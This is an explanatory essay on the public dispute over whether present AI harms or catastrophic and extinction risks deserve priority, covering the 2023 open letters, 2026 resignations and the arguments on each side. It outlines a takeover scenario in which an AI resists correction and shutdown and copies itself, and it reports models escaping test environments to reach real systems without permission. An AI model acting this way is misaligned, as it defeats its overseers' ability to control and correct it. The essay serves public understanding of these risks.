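# Current AI harms and catastrophic AI risk: how the two are compared in public debate

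## What is being compared, and how did it become a public dispute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already injures people, puts some out of work and leads officials to make wrong decisions about others. Some researchers who build AI systems also think future ones could kill everyone. Since 2023, scientists, politicians and journalists have argued in public over which of these problems deserves priority. The argument is hard to follow, partly because participants often use the same words for different comparisons.

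Current harms are the injuries and losses that AI systems in use today cause or contribute to. For example, police may run a still from a shop's camera through facial-recognition software, get back the face of someone who was never in the shop, and arrest that person. Alex Hanna, who studies the labour behind AI, and the linguist Emily Bender list wrongful arrests first among existing dangers in their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, followed by surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography (faked sexual images of real people). Later in the article they name discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers.

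Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes deaths or damage on the scale of a pandemic or a major war, or worse. Any example has to be hypothetical, such as a terrorist group using a capable model to design a pathogen, then releasing it and killing millions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, include large-scale terrorism, state warfare, and damage by systems that act on their own among the catastrophic harms.

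Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) outlines the standard AI scenario, in which a system far more capable than people has goals that conflict with theirs and hides this until it is strong enough to overpower them. Much of the public dispute concerns only extinction, which leaves out a good part of catastrophic risk.

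### Now or later, certain or uncertain, small or large

People who contrast "today's harms" with "tomorrow's doomsday" tend to treat differences in timing, certainty and size as a single distinction. They see current harms as present, certain and limited in size, and catastrophe as future, speculative and enormous. These differences often coincide, but not always. Next year's wrongful arrests are in the future but close to certain, and each will fall on one person. A tenant rejected by a screening program may never learn why, so a harm can be present while AI's part in it is uncertain. A loss that is small for each person can be large in total if the same software handles millions of cases.

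A danger can also be present, uncertain and very large at the same time. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, criticized doomsday talk, but it also described an arms race in AI-powered military technology. That race was already under way, and it said the race raised the risk of catastrophic conflict.

The mixture matters because an objection on one of these points doesn't settle the other two. Häggström quotes the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who dismissed existential risk as a "ghost story", an objection to its probability. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) focuses on timing instead, questioning whether anyone believes that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe us all out. Evidence that the dangerous systems are five years away would bear on the question of timing but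 would do little to change Whittaker's view.

Researchers have commonly labelled the two concerns "near-term" and "long-term", and Häggström proposes dropping these labels. He notes that as late as 2020 and 2021, people who estimated when AI would become capable enough to contest human control tended to expect it to take decades. The most ambitious analysis of that period, by Ajeya Cotra, had a median of about thirty years from 2020, with a very wide spread. After generative AI advanced rapidly, many estimates fell to single-digit years, so a speaker who calls the danger "long-term" may be talking about something that many leading experts think could happen this decade. These are forecasts, and Häggström observes that they tend to be shorter among people closer to San Francisco. But even if the forecasts are wrong, "long-term" is an inaccurate description of what the people worried about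 this danger believe.

"Near-term" is also a poor label for present-day concerns. Häggström's list of them includes AI's carbon footprint, and carbon dioxide from this year's data centres will keep warming the climate for centuries.

People may also confuse "long-term" with longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Häggström used to argue for work on existential risk in longtermist terms. He still thinks the argument is valid but has become reluctant to use it in public. Someone can worry that AI may kill their own children within ten years without having any opinion about people who might live a million years from now.

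### AI ethics and AI safety

Two research communities have formed around these concerns. AI ethics researchers work mainly on current harms involving biased systems, deepfakes and misinformation, privacy, intellectual property, and energy use. AI safety researchers work mainly on catastrophic risk. Much of their work is on alignment, the problem of giving a very capable system goals that people would endorse.

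Outsiders do not always see the difference. The quantum-computing expert Scott Aaronson, who spent a year at OpenAI working on safety, said in a November 2022 talk that he had until recently thought the two names meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström recounts this and thinks it is overstated. He also finds the hostility one-sided. He reports that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, while the safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about what ethicists work on. His account of who is attacking whom calls for some caution because, as he says, his own contributions are mostly on the safety side.

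Research on current harms and research on catastrophic risk overlap more than the public dispute suggests. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe how researchers search a model's training data for both hateful material and dangerous technical information, then filter them out. Research into a model's internal computations could also help expose deception or discrimination that its behaviour does not reveal. The two philosophers conclude that "AI safety" ought to cover any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They argue that the definition matters because a field's boundaries affect who collaborates, which research gets priority and whom politicians consult as experts. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) also call the opposition between ethics and alignment false and treat the familiar portraits of both sides as stereotypes.

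### The letters of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter of 22 March, brought the dispute to a wide public. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed in March, as Goudarzi (2023) reported for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the count later reached 31,810. The letter raises both kinds of worry, citing propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

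The first work in the letter's notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected before the end of the month in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They wrote that the harms of AI were "real and present" and followed from the acts of the people and corporations that deploy it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced on 31 March, they described the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation and wrote that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves". Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that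 "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." These responses already contained the distraction claim, which is that attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention or resources for current harms.

Technological optimists also disliked the letter, but for different reasons. *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* called the pause ill-advised and said that "doomers" had framed the debate more effectively than optimists.

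On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. Goudarzi put the number of signatories at more than 350.

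The sentence does not mention current harms, but the press release calls it crucial to address the damage people already feel. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks.

Critics responded to the sentence the next day with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, and the Nature editorial followed in June. Hanna and Bender's essay came out in August, and Scientific American later printed it under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". In *Nature and the Machines*, published in July, Price and Connelly (2023) disagreed with the Nature editorial and noted that existential risk was by then being discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street.

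Others thought both concerns deserved attention. Brauner and Chan (2023), in the Time article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, took the extinction risk seriously but argued that this was no reason to stop talking about present harms. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration in February 2023, signed another statement against AI harms, as did Gebru. Nelson then wrote that present-day harms and uncertain future hazards both warranted urgent attention, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

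### From the 2025 book to September 2026

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title nearly sums up their position on superhuman AI, and Soares told reporters that time was running out to prevent it (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). The same year the Future of Life Institute opened a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing such systems until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely. It has drawn 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

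On 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on the social platform X that he was leaving Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and the AI industry altogether. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though not fake. In his account, researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

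His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). If that figure comes from X's own counter, it is the number of times the posts appeared on a screen, and fewer people will have read them. Fortune's headline also says he spent three years at "the lab", but the report says he spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

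The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and feared later ones. Headlines such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) included the percentage but not this qualification.

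Fortune reported that two current Anthropic employees responded to Coxon in agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". These reactions came after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that some of their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

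Sceptics responded a few days later. On 12 September the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, described apocalyptic warnings as an established way for the industry to build hype and steer regulation while everyone else lives with AI pollution, AI "nudification" and AI disinformation. She also repeated a report that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. Coxon had already denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". In October the science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, asked why a junior researcher's resignation had caused such a stir when the claims were years old. He suggested that unease had been building for a long time and that the resignation may have triggered the reaction. He objected less to Hubinger's number than to journalists letting the industry set the terms of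 the discussion.

### More than two camps

The dispute has always involved more than ethics against safety. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier, 2023) distinguished between people who fear far-future risks, people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes are doing now, and people motivated by revenue or national security.

Häggström's third group is the accelerationists, who include the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the computer scientist Yann LeCun in his account. They think the main threat is that excessive caution and regulation will slow or stop AI's benefits. Häggström finds that every possible alliance of two groups against the third has had proponents. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts among the ethicists, argued together against Bengio and the physicist Max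 Tegmark on whether existential risk is real. Häggström would prefer an alliance of the ethics and safety groups against the accelerationists. The philosopher Émile Torres groups safety with accelerationism, arguing that both descend from the same futurist movements.

Party politics has since rearranged the field again. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* sets techno-optimists such as Andreessen and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, against followers of Steve Bannon, who see in AI a means for wealthy technology interests to impose "technofeudalism". Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a talk for new AI journalists, remarks that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. (Justen discloses that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety.)

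Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi (2026) interviewed in June, calls the people angry about corporate power "AI populists". In the United States, they have mostly protested and voted against data centres. Some events are hard to assign to one camp. Sun sees the petrol bomb thrown at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as populist anger turned violent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had blamed the attack on the rhetoric of "doomers".

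## On what grounds does each side claim priority?

Those who put current harms first usually point to the evidence for those harms, who is responsible for them and who suffers from them. Those who put catastrophe first say it would be irreversible. Each side also argues that work on its own problem would help with the other. Critics of the extinction warnings question the motives of those who issue them.

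An argument can show that a problem is serious without showing that it should come first. To show that it should, a speaker needs a reason to spend the next research grant, or the next hour of a regulator's time, on that problem instead of the other. Several of the most common arguments fail to do this, though much of their content is true.

### Documented harms and conjectured ones

Four AI researchers, including a vice president at Google, replied in 2023 to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement with a detailed case based on evidence. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote that researchers had already published rigorous studies of the damage AI does and had proposed remedies. They called surveillance, biased decisions and the effects on workers "existing risks, not hypothetical ones". They also argued that the unknowns multiply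 as a forecast reaches further ahead, until planning around it becomes impractical.

The strongest part of this argument is practical. If a police department changes how it uses facial recognition, someone can count the wrongful arrests before and after to see whether the change worked. Nobody can run that test on a method for controlling a system that does not exist yet. A funder with a fixed budget could reasonably prefer the problem where it will learn whether its money helped.

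Gebru also questions who bears the burden of proof. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she told Duran (2026) that when she tells reporters "magical machine gods don't exist", they ask how she knows. She thinks they should put that question to someone else. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, goes further and calls Coxon's warning of extinction "absolutely preposterous".

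Documentation helps us judge whether a harm has happened, but not how bad or how likely a different harm would be. Nobody can document human extinction in advance, and a rule of acting only on documented harms would forbid preparing for any disaster that has not happened before. Richards and colleagues don't follow such a rule themselves. They write that a flawed AI system inside an autonomous nuclear strike system could have drastic consequences, and that if governments are building autonomous weapons of mass destruction, people should do everything they can to stop them. No such disaster has happened, but they take the possibility seriously because it is easy to see how one could.

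It is therefore useful to ask how good the reasoning is that leads from today's systems to a catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates two routes to extinction, and the evidence for them differs. One route is through accidents and deliberate misuse. In 2022 researchers showed that a system built to design medicines could just as easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than known ones. This capability is documented, but killing large numbers of people would take much more than a list of molecules.

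The other route, a takeover by the AI itself, has more steps. People fail to specify exactly what they want from a system. Whatever its goal, the system has reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, because it can't achieve anything if it is switched off. It improves its own abilities until they far exceed human ones. When people notice a problem and try to correct it, the system resists, and by then it can outplan them. Each step needs its own support. The breakouts from test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 are relevant to whether a model will stay within the limits its developers set, but they provide little evidence about whether any system could outplan everybody.

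The argument from evidence therefore justifies more confidence about current harms and gives a reason to fund testable remedies. It supports putting current harms first only if catastrophe is also very improbable. Richards and colleagues claim that it is, calling extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario". But experts disagree about this so widely that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong, as Swoboda and colleagues remark of Hinton and LeCun.

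### Who answers for what a system does

Gebru compares a harmful AI system to a collapsed bridge, after which people ask who built it, not what it decided. She has objected for years to language that hides the builder. In an earlier interview with The Markup, she said that calling language models intelligent anthropomorphises them "in a way that allows these companies to relinquish their responsibility". If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, a company has supplied a faulty product, and courts have long dealt with faulty products.

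In the autumn of 2026 she applied the point to warnings of extinction. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reported that on 29 September President Trump and a group of executives, including Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that such leaders market their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". She also said they lobby to police themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. Her worry seems to be that public discussion of the goals a machine might have leaves less time for discussing its maker's obligations.

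People who fear catastrophe can accept nearly all of this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about uncontrollable AI for many years, wants developers to prove that a product is safe before they deploy it, as makers of other high-stakes technologies must. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell illustrated the need with transcripts of a current harm, in which a chatbot identified a child as suicidal but offered company instead of pointing the child to a therapist. Russell also exposes a weakness in the comparison with a bridge. Engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear, while AI developers, he says, "haven't the faintest idea how these systems actually work", because they grow the systems rather than design them. If he is right, the builder's responsibility is heavier, because selling a structure that nobody can inspect is worse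 than selling one with a known flaw.

Some critics draw a more ambitious conclusion, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct as the argument from human frailty. These critics argue that AI can threaten humanity only where people are careless, greedy, ill-informed or malicious, so reducing those failings would reduce the threat. Since society has good reasons to reduce them anyway, the critics see little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

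Swoboda and colleagues doubt that every danger fits this pattern. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combine their results. A defender could reply that the failure to coordinate was itself a human failing. But if every such failure counts, the claim applies to all harm from any technology and gives no guidance on what to do. To identify the failings that matter most, the defender would have to work out how a takeover might happen, which is the research they hoped to avoid.

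Gebru's comparison is persuasive about liability. A company should answer for its product whether the product rejects a tenant or starts a war. But the comparison doesn't establish which harm should take priority, or how to divide spending between repairing current harms and preventing possible larger ones.

### Who bears the harm

On 1 November 2023, the day Britain opened its AI Safety Summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London about the word "existential". She asked whether the harm was not existential for an older man who lost his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with deepfake images, or the family of a young father imprisoned because of a biased facial-recognition system.

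Whittaker had made a related argument about power. In the passage Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she lists people whom AI systems already put at risk, including low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She says that waiting for a threat that also includes the most privileged person alive implies that threats to everyone else "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world". Gebru traces part of the problem to models' training text. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), she said that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and that systems trained on it entrench existing biases.

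A conversation that Gebru recalls from 2015 shows where the two sides disagree. She asked Musk why he worried so much about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every single human and that AI could. By his test, a disaster that killed a billion of the world's poorest people would rank below one that killed everyone, including him. Gebru told Duran that billionaires dwell on the apocalypse because they are too privileged to imagine anything else attacking them.

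This is a good criticism of a certain kind of attention, but it overlooks that the low-wage workers on Whittaker's list would die in an extinction too. They also have less say than anyone in whether a few companies take that risk. A catastrophe short of extinction would also harm some people more than others. In a severe pandemic, people who cannot work from home or pay for good medical care are usually in more danger. If fairness requires giving extra weight to people who are already badly off, it requires this for both current harms and catastrophic risks, because many of the same people are exposed to both.

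Harris's question has a different difficulty, because she applied the word "existential" to a single life instead of to humanity. That is a fair rebuke to an official who considers one ruined life minor, but it gives no way of comparing one ruined life with the loss of everyone's. Writers on all sides shift between meanings like this. Swoboda and colleagues find that Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without marking the difference, and that Bengio uses "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

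The argument from fairness does show that work on current harms shouldn't wait, though it doesn't require anyone to stop working on catastrophic risk. Whittaker is right that nobody has justified asking people to put up with wrongful arrests until someone has dealt with superintelligence. The argument also gives a reason to seek out people whom the debate overlooks. Brauner and Chan likewise complain that those most affected by automated welfare systems have had little say in the automation.

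### No second attempt

Engineers make most technologies safer by studying failures. When a cracked part causes an airliner to crash, for example, investigators identify it and airlines replace that part on every other aircraft of the type. People who put catastrophe first doubt that this method would work for superhuman AI, because a failure might leave nobody to investigate it. If superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, Swoboda and colleagues write, humanity "likely gets only one chance to get the response right". Safety work would then have to come before the disaster that would prove the danger.

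Many current harms, such as deaths and years lost in prison, are irreversible too. But other people survive and can change the law or withdraw the software, whereas an existential catastrophe would leave no one able to correct the mistake.

Brauner and Chan also point to how long preparation takes. They cite Hinton's 2023 estimate that AI could broadly surpass human cognitive abilities within five to twenty years, more than three of which have now passed. They argue that even twenty years would be a short time to build the international institutions such a technology would need, and that people who discuss the climate routinely consider effects that far ahead.

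Richards and colleagues reply that plans made now for an unknown technology will probably be the wrong ones, and they expect clear signs of danger to arrive in time. They also compare extinction by AI with an asteroid strike, which has happened before but on which governments spend relatively little because other problems are more pressing. The comparison supports their case less than they suppose, because the modest spending on asteroids starts early. Astronomers search for dangerous asteroids now, before anyone has found one on a collision course, because diverting one would take years of preparation.

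The claim that there will be only one chance is also open to question, because it assumes a fairly sudden loss of control. Some experts whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, including Boudreaux at the RAND Corporation, think a severe risk could instead build up slowly as existing problems get worse. In that case people would have many chances to respond, and much of the work on current harms would also help prevent catastrophe.

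Irreversibility, then, is a strong reason to begin early, but it does not determine how much to spend. Someone who applied it without considering probability would have to take unlimited precautions against every imaginable fatal event. Whether a country needs fifty people or fifty thousand working on the problem depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether early work would help.

### Common causes and checkpoints

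If the two kinds of harm have the same causes, a government may not have to choose between them. Brauner and Chan identify two such causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended. Their example is a health-care algorithm meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending to measure need, and because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. Researchers who fear a takeover expect the same kind of error, in which designers give a system the wrong target, but in a system that could do far more damage before anyone corrected the error.

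The other cause is competition with little accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressure to push companies to increasingly hand decisions to more capable systems and to cut back on testing. Their remedies include independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could later catch a system evading human control. They also want public oversight of computing power and more funding for researchers outside industry. They concede that work on the two problems sometimes differs.

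Richards and colleagues also think the problems are connected, but they draw the opposite conclusion about where to begin. They argue that fixing present problems creates checkpoints where people can stop a dangerous development before it goes further. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials. A superintelligent system would notice this, they suggest, and would protect humanity as people protect the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, in which machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories. Such an economy would take a long time to build, and every large step towards it would give people a chance to refuse. They could also refuse to build new data centres, which "do not build themselves", or to put AI in control of weapons of mass destruction.

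The hardest case for them is a system that gets people to do these things on its behalf. They propose starting with the manipulation that already happens, because teaching people to recognise AI-assisted fraud and building software to detect it would also make later manipulation harder.

Swoboda and colleagues set the reasoning out formally. Before a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, grant it access to weapons, and then fail to shut it down. People can intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they can prevent the catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker has addressed the first checkpoint by advising people not to build a doomsday computer. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, relied on the last one in 2016 when he asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn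 the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking of malicious use.

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the checkpoint before a superintelligence exists from those after. They give little weight to the later ones, because a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the earlier checkpoint more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and rival companies would have to agree not to build it. New abilities have often surprised the developers of large models, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the open letter of March 2023 proposed.

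One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised that letter. The paper's point about access is strong, because Richards and colleagues write mostly as if people would have to hand over control, and the models that reached real computer systems in 2026 did so without permission. Its treatment of physical dependence is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues infer from the definition of superintelligence that such a system would probably find ways to acquire resources without human help. But mining copper takes physical work as well as intelligence, and a system that still needed human labour would have to keep deceiving or coercing a great many people. One rejected pause is also weak evidence of what companies would do if the danger were clearer. The checkpoints are real opportunities, and some may be good ones, but the formal argument establishes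 only that people could intervene, not that they would notice in time and agree to act.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has written about AI risk for years, responds differently to the idea of starting with present problems, arguing that self-improving AI would make them worse. If systems speed up their own development, then fraud, surveillance and job losses could all grow faster than regulators can write rules, even if no system ever turns against people. Someone who cares only about the harms on Harris's list would therefore still have a reason to watch what the leading laboratories are trying to build.

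Her point counts against Richards and colleagues' claim, near the end of their essay, that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known risks but "the converse is not true". A government that dealt only with known risks might find them growing faster than it could handle. Work on either kind of risk does not always help with the other. Removing biased or abusive text from training data is a sensible response to current harms, but as Swoboda and colleagues point out, it would do nothing to prevent a takeover on some accounts of how one would happen. The causes that current harms and catastrophic risk share are a good reason to pay for audits and for research into how models work, but people still have to choose among the remaining problems.

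### Who gains from the warning

Much of the argument in the autumn of 2026 was about the people warning of catastrophe, and the simplest accusation was that they are selling something. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity are in effect saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) makes much the same point in Fortune, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that executives are getting rich while the public chooses between apocalypse and redemption.

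Gebru's accusation is about regulation as well as sales. She sees regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In her conversation with Duran, she says the warnings contain a "coded message" that the machine will bring utopia if the right people control it and disaster if anyone else does. She connects the louder warnings with OpenAI's and Anthropic's stock-market plans and the defence contracts they want.

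Ball's version is subtler and does not require anyone to be lying. He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that they now seem to believe it. Journalists then assume that whoever builds a technology must know best what it will do. He quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". A forecast of extinction depends on war, economics and how institutions respond to a threat, and knowing how to train a language model does not make someone an authority on any of these.

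The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also rejected the September warnings, in a post that Hamiel recommends. Newport reports in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Marcus still called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. Newport approved and suggested that Congress should act next.

People who reject the claim that warnings of catastrophic AI risk are a corporate publicity stunt usually point to their history. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the claim was "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades, to long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed (openparliament.ca). In 1965, fifty years before OpenAI was founded, the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that improves its own intelligence. Krueger also conceded that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their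 products, and that a desire to make "tons of money" is one of the things that keeps them in the AI race.

Brauner and Chan, who helped to collect signatures for the 2023 statement, reply that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Swoboda and colleagues add that executives have usually played down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy executives did. Predictions of doom are a risky way to seek light regulation, since they may frighten politicians into passing stricter laws. And some of those giving warnings have left the companies. Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) placed Coxon's fears among concerns already raised inside and outside the industry. A few days after Coxon resigned, a former Google DeepMind employee said that time could be running out, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google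 DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026).

These replies refute the claim that companies invented the fear, but not the claim that companies now use it. An idea can be useful to a firm that is about to sell shares even if it is sixty years old and professors sincerely hold it. Gebru can also answer with her own account, in which the billionaires who have funded AI have talked about existential risk ever since they got involved.

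Even proof of a motive would not show whether AI is dangerous. Tobacco companies had a strong motive to deny that cigarettes cause cancer. That made their denials worthless as evidence, but it took studies of smokers to show that they were false.

In probability theory, what a listener learns from a warning depends on the chance of hearing it if the danger is real, divided by the chance of hearing it if the danger is not. If an executive would issue the warning in either case because it attracts investors, this ratio is one, and the listener's belief should not change. A motive can therefore remove all of a warning's value as evidence. The warning is evidence against the danger only if people with that motive tend to give it more often when it is false.

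Anyone who discounts the executives' claims therefore has to rely on other evidence, including the judgement of people with less to gain. The same discount applies to critics' claims. Gebru and the business professor Ethan Mollick both had new books out when they gave their interviews that autumn, though this does not show that they are wrong about jobs or bias.

Motives matter much more in deciding who should write the rules. If a company profits from voluntary standards, legislators have a good reason not to let it draft them, however likely extinction is. Exaggeration can also cause harm. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), argues that inflated claims about AI have led people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and that these people are then more likely to accept its mistakes.

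### People who hold both concerns

Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, thinks it obvious that people should worry about the apocalypse, but he says in Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that he worries about a thousand other things that are "already going to happen". He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them. He also wants more thought about the benefits, since a technology that is damaging schools might also become a tutor for every child. His view of what matters does not depend on whether worry about the apocalypse actually takes attention away from these issues, which is an empirical question.

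Some writers on the left connect the two concerns through the power of AI companies. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction, but says it clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm and asks why "ruthless private companies" should have such power over the human future. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Garrison Lovely groups extreme labour-market disruption and security dangers under existential risk, and says that managing them means confronting the industry's concentrated power. On this view, a company's motive to exaggerate the risks and the possibility that its warnings are accurate are both further reasons to restrain it.

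Alex Turner ranks extinction above other dangers from AI, but he left his job at Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that his campaign began in January 2026, after federal agents killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the Department of Homeland Security. It soon grew into an attempt to stop Google from signing a military AI contract without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He gathered about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. By his account, Google signed without those limits and he felt he could not stay.

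A person can, without contradiction, think one danger is the greatest in the world and still make refusing to take part in another their first priority, because the second is happening where they work and they might be able to stop it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner also complains about people with reputations for caring about AI ethics and safety. He writes that he asked many of them to act and nearly all declined.

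Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who also left Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over its current military contracts alone. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her reasons with "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse". She and Turner objected to the same kind of work but did not share a view of what AI might do later.

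## How much harm is AI doing now?

People who put current harms first often point out that these harms are documented. The documentation is uneven, and nobody has produced a total. Lawyers, journalists, regulators and companies have each made counts for their own purposes, mostly in the United States. Their counts cover different things, such as lawsuits, arrests and layoffs, so they can't be added together. Some are several years old.

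### Deaths linked to chatbots

News reports and court filings since 2023 link roughly forty deaths worldwide to chatbots. Chatbot users killed about half of these people, and most of the others died by suicide. The links vary widely in strength. One teenager talked to a chatbot for months about wanting to die, while some killers only used one to look something up beforehand.

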